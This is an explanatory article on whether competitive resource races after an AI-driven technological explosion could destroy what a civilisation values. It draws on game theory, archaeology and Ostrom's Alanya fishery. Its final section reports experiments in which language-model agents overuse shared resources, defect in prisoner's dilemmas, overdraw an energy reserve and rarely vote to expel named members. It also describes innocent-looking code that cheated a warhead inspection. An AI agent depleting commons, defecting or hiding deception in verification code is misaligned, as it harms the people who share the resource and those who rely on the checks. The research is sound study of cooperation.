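# Could races for resources destroy what an advanced civilisation values?

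## What a resource race after a technological explosion is, and how it differs from older conflicts

A resource race after a technological explosion is a hypothetical contest in which states, companies, AI systems or their descendants compete for energy, matter, territory and influence while technology advances many times faster than it has in modern history. Economists and philosophers have written about the possibility since the 1990s, largely because such a contest might end very badly even if every participant acts sensibly given its own goals. It might kill everyone, or it might produce a rich and busy civilisation that lasts for billions of years but contains little that anyone alive today would care about.

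### The basic terms

A *technological explosion* is the burst of progress that starts the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably cause one, fitting a century of progress into a decade. Their argument is mostly about research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the effort AI systems can supply grows at least 25-fold a year. In their growth model, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find, total effort must rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress. In their cautious scenario, it rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They grant that slow experiments and scarce equipment would limit progress, but still think a century's progress in a decade is more likely than not. If robots then take over physical work, factories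 can build factories, and output could double every few years or even every few months. These are all forecasts, and the one about factories is less certain than the rest.

Far more energy would be available to race for than humans now produce. By the same paper's figures, human energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and Earth receives only about two-billionths of the Sun's output.

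*Competitive optimisation* is a process in which actors, or the forces that select among them, keep improving whatever wins resources or power. Sometimes people drive it on purpose, as when a firm copies a rival's cheaper method. It also happens without anyone choosing it, through a *selection effect* in which actors who happen to have a winning trait multiply, the others dwindle, and the survivors end up sharing the trait. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said that groups must adopt whatever gives a rival its advantage or lose their resources to the fitter group. The spread of farming is the standard historical example.

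The winners are usually improving a *partial objective*, a goal that covers only part of what matters to the whole, such as one company's profit or one state's security. This is often harmless, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a simple mathematical model to work out when it stops being so. In the model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so eventually more of one feature means less of another. The person hands the work to a machine whose objective includes only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimisation settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted feature at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, the machine could take a little from it, spend the freed resources on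 an included feature and score higher, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

Their example is a system that ranks posts on a website. Four things matter equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In an invented case, the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and the system is told to raise only revenue and engagement. The total may rise to 20 at first, as the four pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5. But if none can fall below zero, they finish near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of about 14.

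That is a modest loss, and the theorem does not guarantee a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if the neglected features can fall far enough and growth elsewhere cannot keep making up for them. They also show that a person who revises the machine's objective at regular intervals can end up better off. But their model has one machine and one owner, while a race has many actors and possibly nobody with the power to revise their goals. The theorem therefore applies to races only by analogy, though the lack of anyone to revise those goals would make the analogy more worrying.

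### Dying out, or surviving for nothing

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently destroy most of the good it might have achieved. An *existential catastrophe* is the event itself. A war that leaves no survivors would qualify, and so would a future in which machines replace biological people and run an immensely wealthy economy but have no conscious experience. Bostrom calls the latter kind of failure "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches *technological maturity*, the state in which nearly every possible and useful technology exists, but permanently achieves only a small part of the good it could have done. This could also happen if minds survived in vast numbers but were far less happy than they could have been.

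Judging whether a thriving machine economy is a catastrophe requires an ethical theory, as Bostrom acknowledges, whereas establishing whether everyone has died does not. People who agree on every fact about such an economy could still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, begins from a familiar worry that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety because safety measures reduce performance. Decision-makers under competitive pressure have the same reason to sacrifice any other human value that trades off against performance. Dafoe suggests privacy and relative equality as possible present-day examples. Dafoe uses the term *value erosion* for the permanent and drastic loss of a civilisation's potential through such competition, which can happen without extinction.

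Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi does not assume that such a future would be bad, since competition that nobody designed produced much of the present world, which contains many good things. But fitness and goodness are different properties, so they are unlikely to match perfectly. If the best futures are vastly better than the merely good ones, an imperfect match could mean losing a great deal of value. Value erosion is therefore possible, but Assadi leaves open how likely or severe it would be.

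### Races that an agreement could end, and one that it could not

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a public talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks writers on competition tend to conflate. One is the *negative-sum race*, which leaves every participant worse off, by its own standards, than some available agreement would. Arms races are the usual example, because both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. The other is a lasting disadvantage of good values, which would remain even if the participants could make any agreement they liked.

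To see the difference, suppose two actors, A and B, each hold 100 units of a resource, and an unclaimed prize of 120 units lies between them. Either can burn 50 units to try to reach the prize first. If neither does, they split the prize equally and each has 100 + 60 = 160. If only A does, A has 100 − 50 + 120 = 170 and B keeps its 100. If both do, they split the prize equally again and each has 100 − 50 + 60 = 110.

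| | B holds back | B burns |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 160, B 160 | A 100, B 170 |
| **A burns** | A 170, B 100 | A 110, B 110 |

Burning gives A 170 units instead of 160 if B holds back, and 110 instead of 100 if B burns. A therefore gains 10 units by burning in either case, and B faces the same figures, so both burn. They finish with 220 units between them, when they would have had 320 if both had held back.

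Each actor gains only 10 units by burning, while the other loses 60. A mere promise to hold back will not withstand even that small temptation. But if both can bind themselves to forfeit more than 10 units for burning, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Neither wants the waste, so both want this arrangement, and each would give up as much as 50 units to get it. This is why Carlsmith regards negative-sum races as the easier problem and is fairly optimistic about avoiding many of them.

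With the same resources, B could instead be a *locust*, Carlsmith's label (which he came to regret during the talk) for an actor that values expansion and consumption for their own sake. If B values each unit burned as much as three units held, the outcome in which both burn is worth 110 + 150 = 260 to B, while the peaceful split is still worth 160. B might sign a promise to hold back, but would then break it. Even if A offered B all 50 units that A gains from peace, B would have only 210, still less than 260. Setting a good example wouldn't help either, because A would end up with 100 instead of 110. To deter B, the forfeit would have to exceed 160 units. B would never agree to that, so somebody would have to impose it.

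The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. If B valued a burned unit at only one and a half held units, mutual burning would be worth 185 to B, and A could buy B off for a little over 25, provided the deal could be enforced. A can no longer buy B off once B values a burned unit at more than two held units. A questioner at the talk similarly suggested that partial locusts would presumably appear long before complete ones. Carlsmith replied that the same concerns apply to the drift towards power-seeking, even if it never produces a perfect locust.

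A hopeful reply is that one actor can at least copy its rival, so that neither falls behind. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the general form of this idea: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. If so, an actor who wants happy people and an actor who wants paperclips would compete in the same way and differ only in what they finally built.

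Carlsmith doubts that this holds against locusts. Suppose burning an entire galaxy lets an actor reach the next one 1% faster. A locust would gladly burn it, but anyone who wanted the galaxy for something can't do the same without destroying what they were competing for. Good values may be at a disadvantage in other ways too. Wei Dai, commenting beneath Christiano's essay, raised a different difficulty, which is that capturing as much influence as a rival doesn't guarantee a good outcome from that influence. The two-actor example illustrates this. When both burn, A ends up with as much as B, but with 50 units less than it would have had under the peaceful split.

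The threat from locusts should not be overstated, however. Carlsmith admits that the argument has an unfair advantage, because he can search all possible values for one that beats good values, while real competition may never produce it. He also says that his account of competition is loose. It involves some search over strategies, some scarcity, and winners who use their gains to win again. A commenter on the transcript put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, so ignoring locusts entirely would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. No calculation supports the 80% estimate, and even if it is right, 20% is a lot to lose.

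### What is new, and what is only guesswork

People have always fought over resources, and no war or conquest has wiped out humanity. Why should a resource race after a technological explosion be different?

One reason is that the competitors could multiply quickly. Human populations take decades to double, but an AI system is software, so anyone with its files and enough hardware can run another copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 from additional computing hardware and 10 from running the systems more efficiently. Copies might become actors with their own property and aims, but this is conjecture. If they do, a rule of one vote per copy would give most political power to whichever of them copied itself fastest.

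Values could also change faster. Developers already shape the behaviour of AI systems through training, although there is no agreed way to make sure of the goals behind it. Assadi imagines digital minds that modify themselves to suit their work and shed whatever does not help, much as whales lost their feet. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that explosive growth would reward the states and companies with the fewest scruples, because caution about safety or ethics would slow the others down. These ideas about what selection would do are reasonable, but so far they are only guesses.

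The destructive power of the world's explosives rose about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange of today's arsenals. They suggest engineered pathogens, far larger nuclear stockpiles and swarms of tiny drones as weapons that could reach nearly everyone. They calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, though this covers only storing the drones, not delivering them to their targets.

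Distance used to protect people. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, Assadi's example, kept their way of life because farming peoples had no ships that could reach them. Aircraft and missiles can now reach every inhabited place. Still, Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, unless somebody can explain why they would not. Self-sustaining colonies in space would again provide refuge, at least from disasters confined to one planet. The dangerous period may therefore be the time between the development of the weapons and the establishment of the colonies. Colonies would not offer the same refuge from value erosion, because competitors can carry it with them.

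Winning might also last longer than it used to. In recent centuries, new technology has kept displacing the dominant arrangement, usually before selection could eliminate the alternatives. Assadi argues that if discovery eventually slows down, a winning practice could stay dominant indefinitely. This depends on technology having something like an end, and nobody knows whether it does.

Humans, meanwhile, would think no faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

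Some of the same technology might make agreement easier than it was in older conflicts. Drawing on work about the causes of war, Assadi gives two reasons why even rational rivals fail to make a deal that would benefit both. They may hide information about their own strength, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and consider dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40. The weaker country still has reason to refuse, because the stronger one could use its new resources to demand more later.

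Advanced AI could help with both obstacles. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI delegates that share secrets, agree on terms and then forget everything except the deal. Because AI systems can be copied exactly, one built to uphold a treaty could stay unchanged and last indefinitely. Rivals might jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce an agreement between them, or show each other the code of the systems they rely on. If any of this worked, it would end the negative-sum race in the two-actor example, leaving only the problem of the locusts.

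This is all conjecture for now, and Assadi gives a good reason for caution. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on a scenario in which two states inspect each other's warheads. The winning program looked like an honest detector, but during a real inspection it changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could count as a warhead. A state could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The trick was hidden in ordinary code, which is written for people to read. Assadi warns that if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings hardly better than people understand their own brains.

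## What past competition shows: farming, states and Rapa Nui

Researchers can check claims about past human competition against bones, genes and written records, but nobody can yet test predictions about treaty bots or minds that copy themselves. Much of what researchers have found is more complicated than the accounts given by writers on the future.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago. Crops feed more people than the same area of wild land, so farming groups grew larger than foraging ones and tended to win when the two fought over land. Foragers could move away, die or take up farming themselves, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Assadi adds that early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they replaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called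 the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, since no one chose it.

The example works only if early farmers were worse off and farming spread for some reason other than offering an easier living, but neither point is quite settled.

The evidence on health comes mostly from skeletons. Hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth, so archaeologists treat short adult height as a sign of either. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 separate analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, although in some regions height held steady or rose. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described impaired growth followed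 by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

But height is also strongly hereditary, and migration greatly changed the populations of prehistoric Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* uses ancient DNA to estimate how tall Europeans were genetically predisposed to be. Its estimates are high for hunter-gatherers and drop sharply when farming arrives. The first European farmers may therefore have been short because of their ancestry.

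Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations by studying bones and DNA from the same 167 people. They compared each person's height, estimated from the long bones, with a polygenic score calculated from the DNA, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants on height. After accounting for this score, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would turn up about 4% of the time. The shortfall then shrank. By the same measure, people of the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages were 1.95, 2.70 and 3.27 cm taller than Neolithic people.

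When the team also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap between farmers and earlier foragers fell to 2.82 cm, and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance rose to 12%, above the usual 5% threshold. In their 2021 preprint, an earlier version with 160 people, Marciniak and colleagues argued that this adjustment partly counts the same genes twice, so it probably corrects too much. They also acknowledged that the polygenic score misses much of the genetic influence on height. In that sample, the score explained only about 4% of the variation in height, and only 24 of the 160 people had lived before farming.

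Other signs of childhood stress are harder to interpret. Of the Neolithic skulls complete enough for a full check, 13 out of 14 had pitted bone or defective tooth enamel, but so did 11 out of 12 from the Bronze Age, when height had largely recovered. The sample had too few forager skulls for a useful comparison. An earlier study by Cox and colleagues, which used over a thousand skeletons and over a thousand genomes (mostly from different people), found little change in average height or in height predicted from DNA when farming arrived. A loss of a few centimetres in Europe is plausible, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

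Shorter bodies might also reflect something other than hunger. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports smaller bodies alongside a growing population in the central Mediterranean, and suggests that early farmers' bodies may have put more energy into having children and less into growth. This would fit Assadi's account rather well, because selection favours having more surviving children whether or not the parents are thriving.

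As for an easier living, Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, asked how much food an hour of work produced under each way of life. Farmers' hours in the field are only part of the cost. They also had to process grain, store it, save seed, wait for the harvest and risk losing it. Bowles put all of this into one formula:

calories per hour = *Kfcμ* / *H*(*p* + *s*(1 + *δd*))

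Here *K* is the harvest in kilograms, *f* the edible share and *c* the calories per kilogram. The factor *μ* reduces the total to allow for bad years. *H* is the hours of field work and *p* the processing time per hour of field work. The ratio *s* is the whole harvest divided by what is left to eat after storage losses and seed. The farmer discounts the harvest at an annual rate *δ* over the delay of *d* years.

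Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 hours in the field produce 100 kg of grain, 60% of it edible, at 3,500 calories per edible kilogram. Counting only field work, the return is 2,100 calories an hour. It falls to about 850 if we add 80 hours of processing, subtract a fifth of the harvest for storage losses and seed, apply Bowles's risk factor of 0.92, and discount the result by 2% a year for a nine-month wait.

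The 2% is Bowles's estimate of how much delay reduces reproductive success. People discount delayed rewards much more steeply, by around 20% a year even in rich countries, and at that rate the same harvest is worth about 860 calories an hour. A person deciding whether to plant would therefore find farming less attractive than its effect on their number of descendants would justify. This is a small example of how a practice can spread even though people dislike it.

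According to the Associated Press (2011), Bowles concluded that early farming produced only about three-fifths as much food as foraging. The estimate relies on data from recent farmers and foragers, and Bowles lists the likely distortions, most of which make farming look too productive compared with foraging. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers live mostly on poor land. Bowles therefore looks to population growth and military strength to explain why farming spread.

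Research on living populations suggests the opposite. Kraft (2021) argues that farming doesn't necessarily mean longer hours, and a news release from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that people who mix farming with foraging get two or three times as much energy for their work as hunter-gatherers do. Modern crops and tools may explain part of the difference from Bowles's findings, but they can't explain all of it, because Bowles also used data on recent farmers. Another part may be that Bowles counted cereals, which take a long time to process.

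*Spread of the cycles* further complicates the claim that no one chose farming. It describes foraging as the better option while people are few. Each extra forager finds less as the land fills up, whereas farmers with spare land can clear more of it, so past a certain density some farming is worthwhile. If numbers fall, people can go back to foraging, as some historical groups did. On this account, many individuals sensibly chose farming given how many neighbours they had, though nobody chose the crowded world that resulted from their combined choices.

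### War and the growth of states

Competition between farming societies later produced much larger ones. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested whether war explained why huge states appeared in some regions and not in others. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, they simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE.

They divided the map into squares 100 km across. Each square with farming starts as an independent community, which may have some "ultrasocial" traits, institutions such as a bureaucracy that help hold large groups together. Maintaining these traits takes resources, so communities lose them more easily than they gain them. Neighbours attack one another. Larger states with more ultrasocial traits usually win, though mountains favour the defender. The winner annexes the square and sometimes imposes its own traits on the people there,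 more often if it has better military technology. States also break up, especially large ones with few ultrasocial traits. Military technology begins at the edge of the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where mounted warfare developed, and spreads outwards.

Without war, communities in the simulation would mostly lose their costly institutions. Where war is intense, communities that keep these institutions conquer those that don't. Turchin and colleagues compared how often each square of the map fell inside a large state in the simulation and in the historical record. The simulation accounted for 65% of the historical variation, but a version without the spread of military technology accounted for only 16%.

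The result is striking for such simple rules, but the team placed the new weapons on the steppe by hand, so anything else that made states more likely near the steppe could produce a similar map. The simulation also leaves out trade and epidemics. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) later compared rival explanations statistically and found that both factors in its title helped to predict where large societies arose. If distance from the steppe is a fair measure of war, then war and the time people had had to develop institutions both contributed.

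Independent tests are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use the same database, Seshat, which Turchin helped to found. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often shrunk or become simpler, although growth has been more common.

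If Turchin and colleagues are even roughly right, violent competition selected for institutions that let millions of strangers live together. This counts against the view that competition only destroys what people value. But the simulation doesn't measure how well people live, so it treats a state that builds courts the same as one that drives its peasants harder if both win the same wars.

### Did Rapa Nui destroy itself?

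Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, lies in the Pacific about 3,700 km from South America. Polynesians settled it by about 1250 and carved its famous stone statues. In the popular account, a population of some 15,000 cut down the trees, ran out of food and turned to war and cannibalism, leaving only 1,500 to 3,000 people when Europeans arrived in 1722. This story has become a standard warning about using up limited resources.

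In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) looked for the collapse in the DNA of 15 islanders, whose remains collectors had taken to France in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The islanders had probably all been born before the disasters of the 1860s. After a population crash, the survivors' descendants share an unusual number of recent ancestors, which leaves traces in their genomes. From these traces the team estimated the island's effective population size, a measure of genetic variety that rises and falls with the number of parents but is not a headcount. The estimate was lowest about 28 generations before the 15 people were born, which the team connects with the settlement of the island, and then rose steadily.

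A curve of this kind can fit more than one history, so the team simulated many, each with a first bottleneck at settlement and a possible second one in the 1600s, and compared the simulated genomes with the real ones. The best match had no second bottleneck and growth of less than 0.3% a year. Histories in which 10% to 50% of the population survived the 1600s did not fit. A second measure, the total length of DNA that people had inherited in identical copies from both parents, was less sensitive and ruled out only crashes that left 20% or less of the population. The popular account, in which about 10% to 20% survived, does not fit either measure.

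A milder decline, with more than half the islanders surviving, remains possible. The genomes also provide no evidence about the environment. The island did lose its trees, probably through felling and the rats that the settlers brought, and without timber for canoes the islanders gave up long voyages. That was a serious loss, but it did not kill them, so Rapa Nui is not an example of people racing one another to extinction.

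Rapa Nui's documented catastrophe came from outside. European visitors killed islanders and brought new diseases. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and smallpox followed, until about 110 people remained. Restraint among the islanders could not have protected them from these attacks and diseases.

### How the fishers of Alanya stopped racing

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how people who share a resource make their own rules for it. One of the best-known cases in her 1990 book *Governing the commons* is Alanya, on the Mediterranean coast of Turkey. The number of boats there had grown since about 1960, and fishers fought over the best places, setting nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. This was a small negative-sum race, which the fishers ended over about 15 years by working out their own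 rules.

SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025) describes how the fishers shared their fishing sites. Each September they met in a coffee house, listed the usable sites and drew lots for them. The sites were far enough apart that the nets did not interfere with each other. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, when the migrating fish turned round, and one site west every day after that until the season ended. When there were more boats than sites, as in 1983 (37 boats for 34 sites), a few fishers drew no starting site and waited their turn.

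A fisher who draws a poor site in a lottery may gain by moving to a better one. Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, analyses this problem as a game. Suppose the best site is worth 14 to a fisher who has it alone, the next best is worth 6, and two fishers on the same site split its catch. Each prefers half of the best site, 7, to all of the other, 6, so both fish the best site and take 14 between them when they could have had 20. Drawing lots does not solve this by itself, because the loser still does better by intruding. If the best site were worth only 8, intruding would bring in 4 instead of 6, and the lottery would need no enforcement. In fisheries like Alanya's, the best site yields more than twice as much as the worst, so a fisher who draws the worst site would gain by intruding on the best.

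If an intruder loses the whole catch when someone notices, intruding is worth 7 multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, while staying put is worth 6. The loser therefore does better by staying put if the chance of being caught is more than one in seven. In Alanya it was close to certain, because the rightful fisher turned up at the site that same day to set a net, so nobody had to pay for patrols.

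Rotation also gave every boat a turn at the good sites, which evened out catches over a season and left less to gain by cheating. A fisher who stayed on at a good site would block a different neighbour each day, until most of the fleet had a grievance. Offenders faced anger at the coffee house, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. The fishers also left a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, though according to SES Library, neither would have been likely to enforce it.

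The Alanya rules listed by SES Library allocate fishing sites but do not limit the catch, so they ended the race for sites without necessarily protecting the fish. Alanya is also not typical. Ostrom's cases included failures, among them other fisheries in Turkey (Acheson 2011). Ostrom (1999) later concluded only that people who share a resource do not inevitably ruin it. They seem to do worse when they are strangers and can't easily be observed. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* describes overfishing as especially bad in waters outside any country's jurisdiction, where illegal and unreported catches are a serious problem.

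Alanya's scheme did not last either. It was an agreement among the fishers that never included the hotels, and by 2005, Kaivanto writes, decades of tourist development had displaced the fishing altogether.

### Actors that copy themselves or can destroy everyone

Farming shows that a way of life can take over most of the world without anyone deciding that it should, and quite possibly while making people's lives harder for a long time. This makes one part of the worry about future races hard to dismiss. But countries sometimes resist competitive pressure. Assadi points out that many have kept tighter restrictions on nuclear power than on fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies.

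The history is a poorer guide to actors that can copy themselves, partly because they can multiply much faster. In the best-fitting histories of Rapa Nui, the population grew by at most 0.3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes over 230 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate 25-fold yearly growth in the number of AI systems the world can run, which would double the number in less than three months. Alanya's fishers needed about 15 years to work out their rules, and the number of boats they had to deal with stayed roughly the same during any one season.

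Copying would also distort the lottery. If one of the 37 skippers in the 1983 draw had been able to enter 100 copies, that skipper and the copies would have held 101 of the 137 lots and could have expected about 25 of the 34 sites. The obvious remedy is to give all the copies one lot between them, which would be easy in a small port where everyone knows everyone. Among software agents, somebody would first have to establish which ones count as the same participant, and Alanya's experience doesn't show how to do that.

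Early farmers were stunted but still people, and their descendants regained much of the lost height. Human biology limited how far selection could change them in a few thousand years. Editable minds might have no such limit, so the farmers' recovery is only weak evidence that those minds would recover too.

History is almost no help in judging whether competition could destroy everyone. If some earlier contest had killed all humans, nobody would be here to write about it, so the survival of some people in every known war is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Alanya's rules also came out of years of quarrels, and they worked by punishing people afterwards. When someone intruded, another fisher lost a day's fish, and the neighbours could deal with it that evening. If a single violation could kill all the neighbours, the rules would have to prevent the first one.

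## Experiments in which AI agents compete or share a resource

Researchers who put AI agents in charge of a simulated fishery can rerun the same season as often as they like and change one rule at a time, which no one could do with the fishers of Alanya. The agents are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and each has a goal and a few actions to choose from.

### Five agents and a lake

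Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A group succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

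Suppose the lake is full. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double back to 100, so the group can do the same every month and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, which double to 50. Going back to 10 tons each, which was safe a month earlier, would now empty the lake. The agents would have to cut their catch to 5 tons each to keep the stock at 50.

Piatti and colleagues ran this game and two others with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most models never succeeded. Agents running on the weakest models emptied the lake in the first month, catching 20 tons each.

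Most of these groups apparently failed because they misjudged the consequences of their harvests, and greed seems to have mattered less. That makes them a poor model of a race between actors who understand what they are doing. When each model chose a harvest with no group to consider, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and models that did better on this test kept their groups going longer. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much added about four months to the average group's survival. Agents who couldn't talk to one another overused the resource by 22% more.

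In one variation, the team gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a norm, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3% (5 of 15). In some of the surviving groups, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Those models are now well out of date. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer ones, though not the strongest available, on a harsher version of the lake. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a round, from its catch or savings, and dropped out for good if it fell short. A group succeeded only if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent dropped out. The lake could yield 50 tons a round and the five agents needed only 35, but just 21 of 40 groups (52.5%) succeeded. That is very close to GPT-4o's score in 2024, but the two scores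 can't be compared because Rehm's agents also had to eat.

GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs, apparently because each agent took exactly 7 tons of fish. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all five, usually emptying the lake within three rounds. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but most of its agents starved even though the lake could have fed them, presumably because they were too cautious.

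Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The number of successful groups rose from 21 to 30. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after allowing for the six comparisons Rehm made, so the result is encouraging but not solid.

But when the lake shrank until its yield over the game only just met the group's needs, 2 groups in 40 succeeded, with or without laws. When it shrank further, to a yield of 28 tons, one group succeeded with laws and none did without them. Four agents need exactly 28 tons, so expelling one member in time could have saved the rest, and Rehm's measure allows for expulsion. Agents often proposed expulsion, but when the ballot named the agents who would have to go, voters passed only 1.6% of such laws.

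To find out why, Rehm put one expulsion law to a vote thousands of times, in slightly different versions. It passed 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 54.7% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the expulsion would happen later. Many voters who approved the second version described the expulsion in their own words, so they had understood it.

Savings helped more than laws alone. With a common treasury of 100 tons, enough to cover the shortfall for the whole game, 11 of 40 groups succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members. The other 29 failed even though the treasury held enough to save everyone. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, also produced 11 successes, all by shrinking the group.

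Resources might be plentiful after a technological explosion, at least at first, and these agents did cope better when they were. But abundance did not always prevent overuse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes four agents that generate spare electricity by day, run short at night and draw on a shared reserve. Each was instructed to keep its own supply running, with no mention of protecting the reserve. They overdrew it, although a benchmark calculation showed that they could have sustained it.

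### When agents can make binding deals

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games small enough to leave little room for miscalculation. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. The recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

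*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had attributed free-riding on others' contributions to models trained to reason at length, but Tewolde and colleagues later found that recent models without such reasoning also defect. Defection is the correct answer to the question the models were set, so it shows that they can follow a selfish instruction to its logical conclusion, not that they would choose to be selfish on their own.

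The team then let the players propose and vote on contracts. A contract could, for example, require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. A lone defector would then keep 1 point instead of 3, and the player who cooperated would get 2 instead of 0. If both defected, the transfers would cancel out and each would still have 1. Cooperating would therefore earn 2 points and defecting would earn 1, whatever the other player did. The forfeit that would stop two rivals from using up their resources in a race for a prize works the same way.

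On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without help. They averaged 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with a mediator who could play on their behalf, and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly. With reputation, where partners kept changing but could see one another's records, they averaged only 0.32, and 0.23 when the records also covered their past partners' histories. In theory, all of these methods can support full cooperation among selfish players, except perhaps the simpler kind of reputation, so the differences come from how the models play.

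Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a selection effect, in which users keep switching to whichever model earns most. Without contracts or other help, the relatively cooperative GPT-4o died out and the average fell to 0.02. With contracts, a mediator or repeated play, the average rose to 0.99 or higher. Selection favoured cooperation once the rules made it more profitable. This is encouraging for anyone who can set the rules, but the software enforced every contract perfectly, and rivals in a real race would have to build a system that could do the same.

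Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for three games. The models were told to be selfish when writing half of the strategies and to serve the group when writing the other half. A simulated population of 512 users played these strategies anonymously, without messages or contracts, so nobody could enforce an agreement. After each set of games, each user compared scores with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had scored higher.

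The table shows how much of the possible gain in total welfare the population achieved after about 2,000 rounds of copying.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

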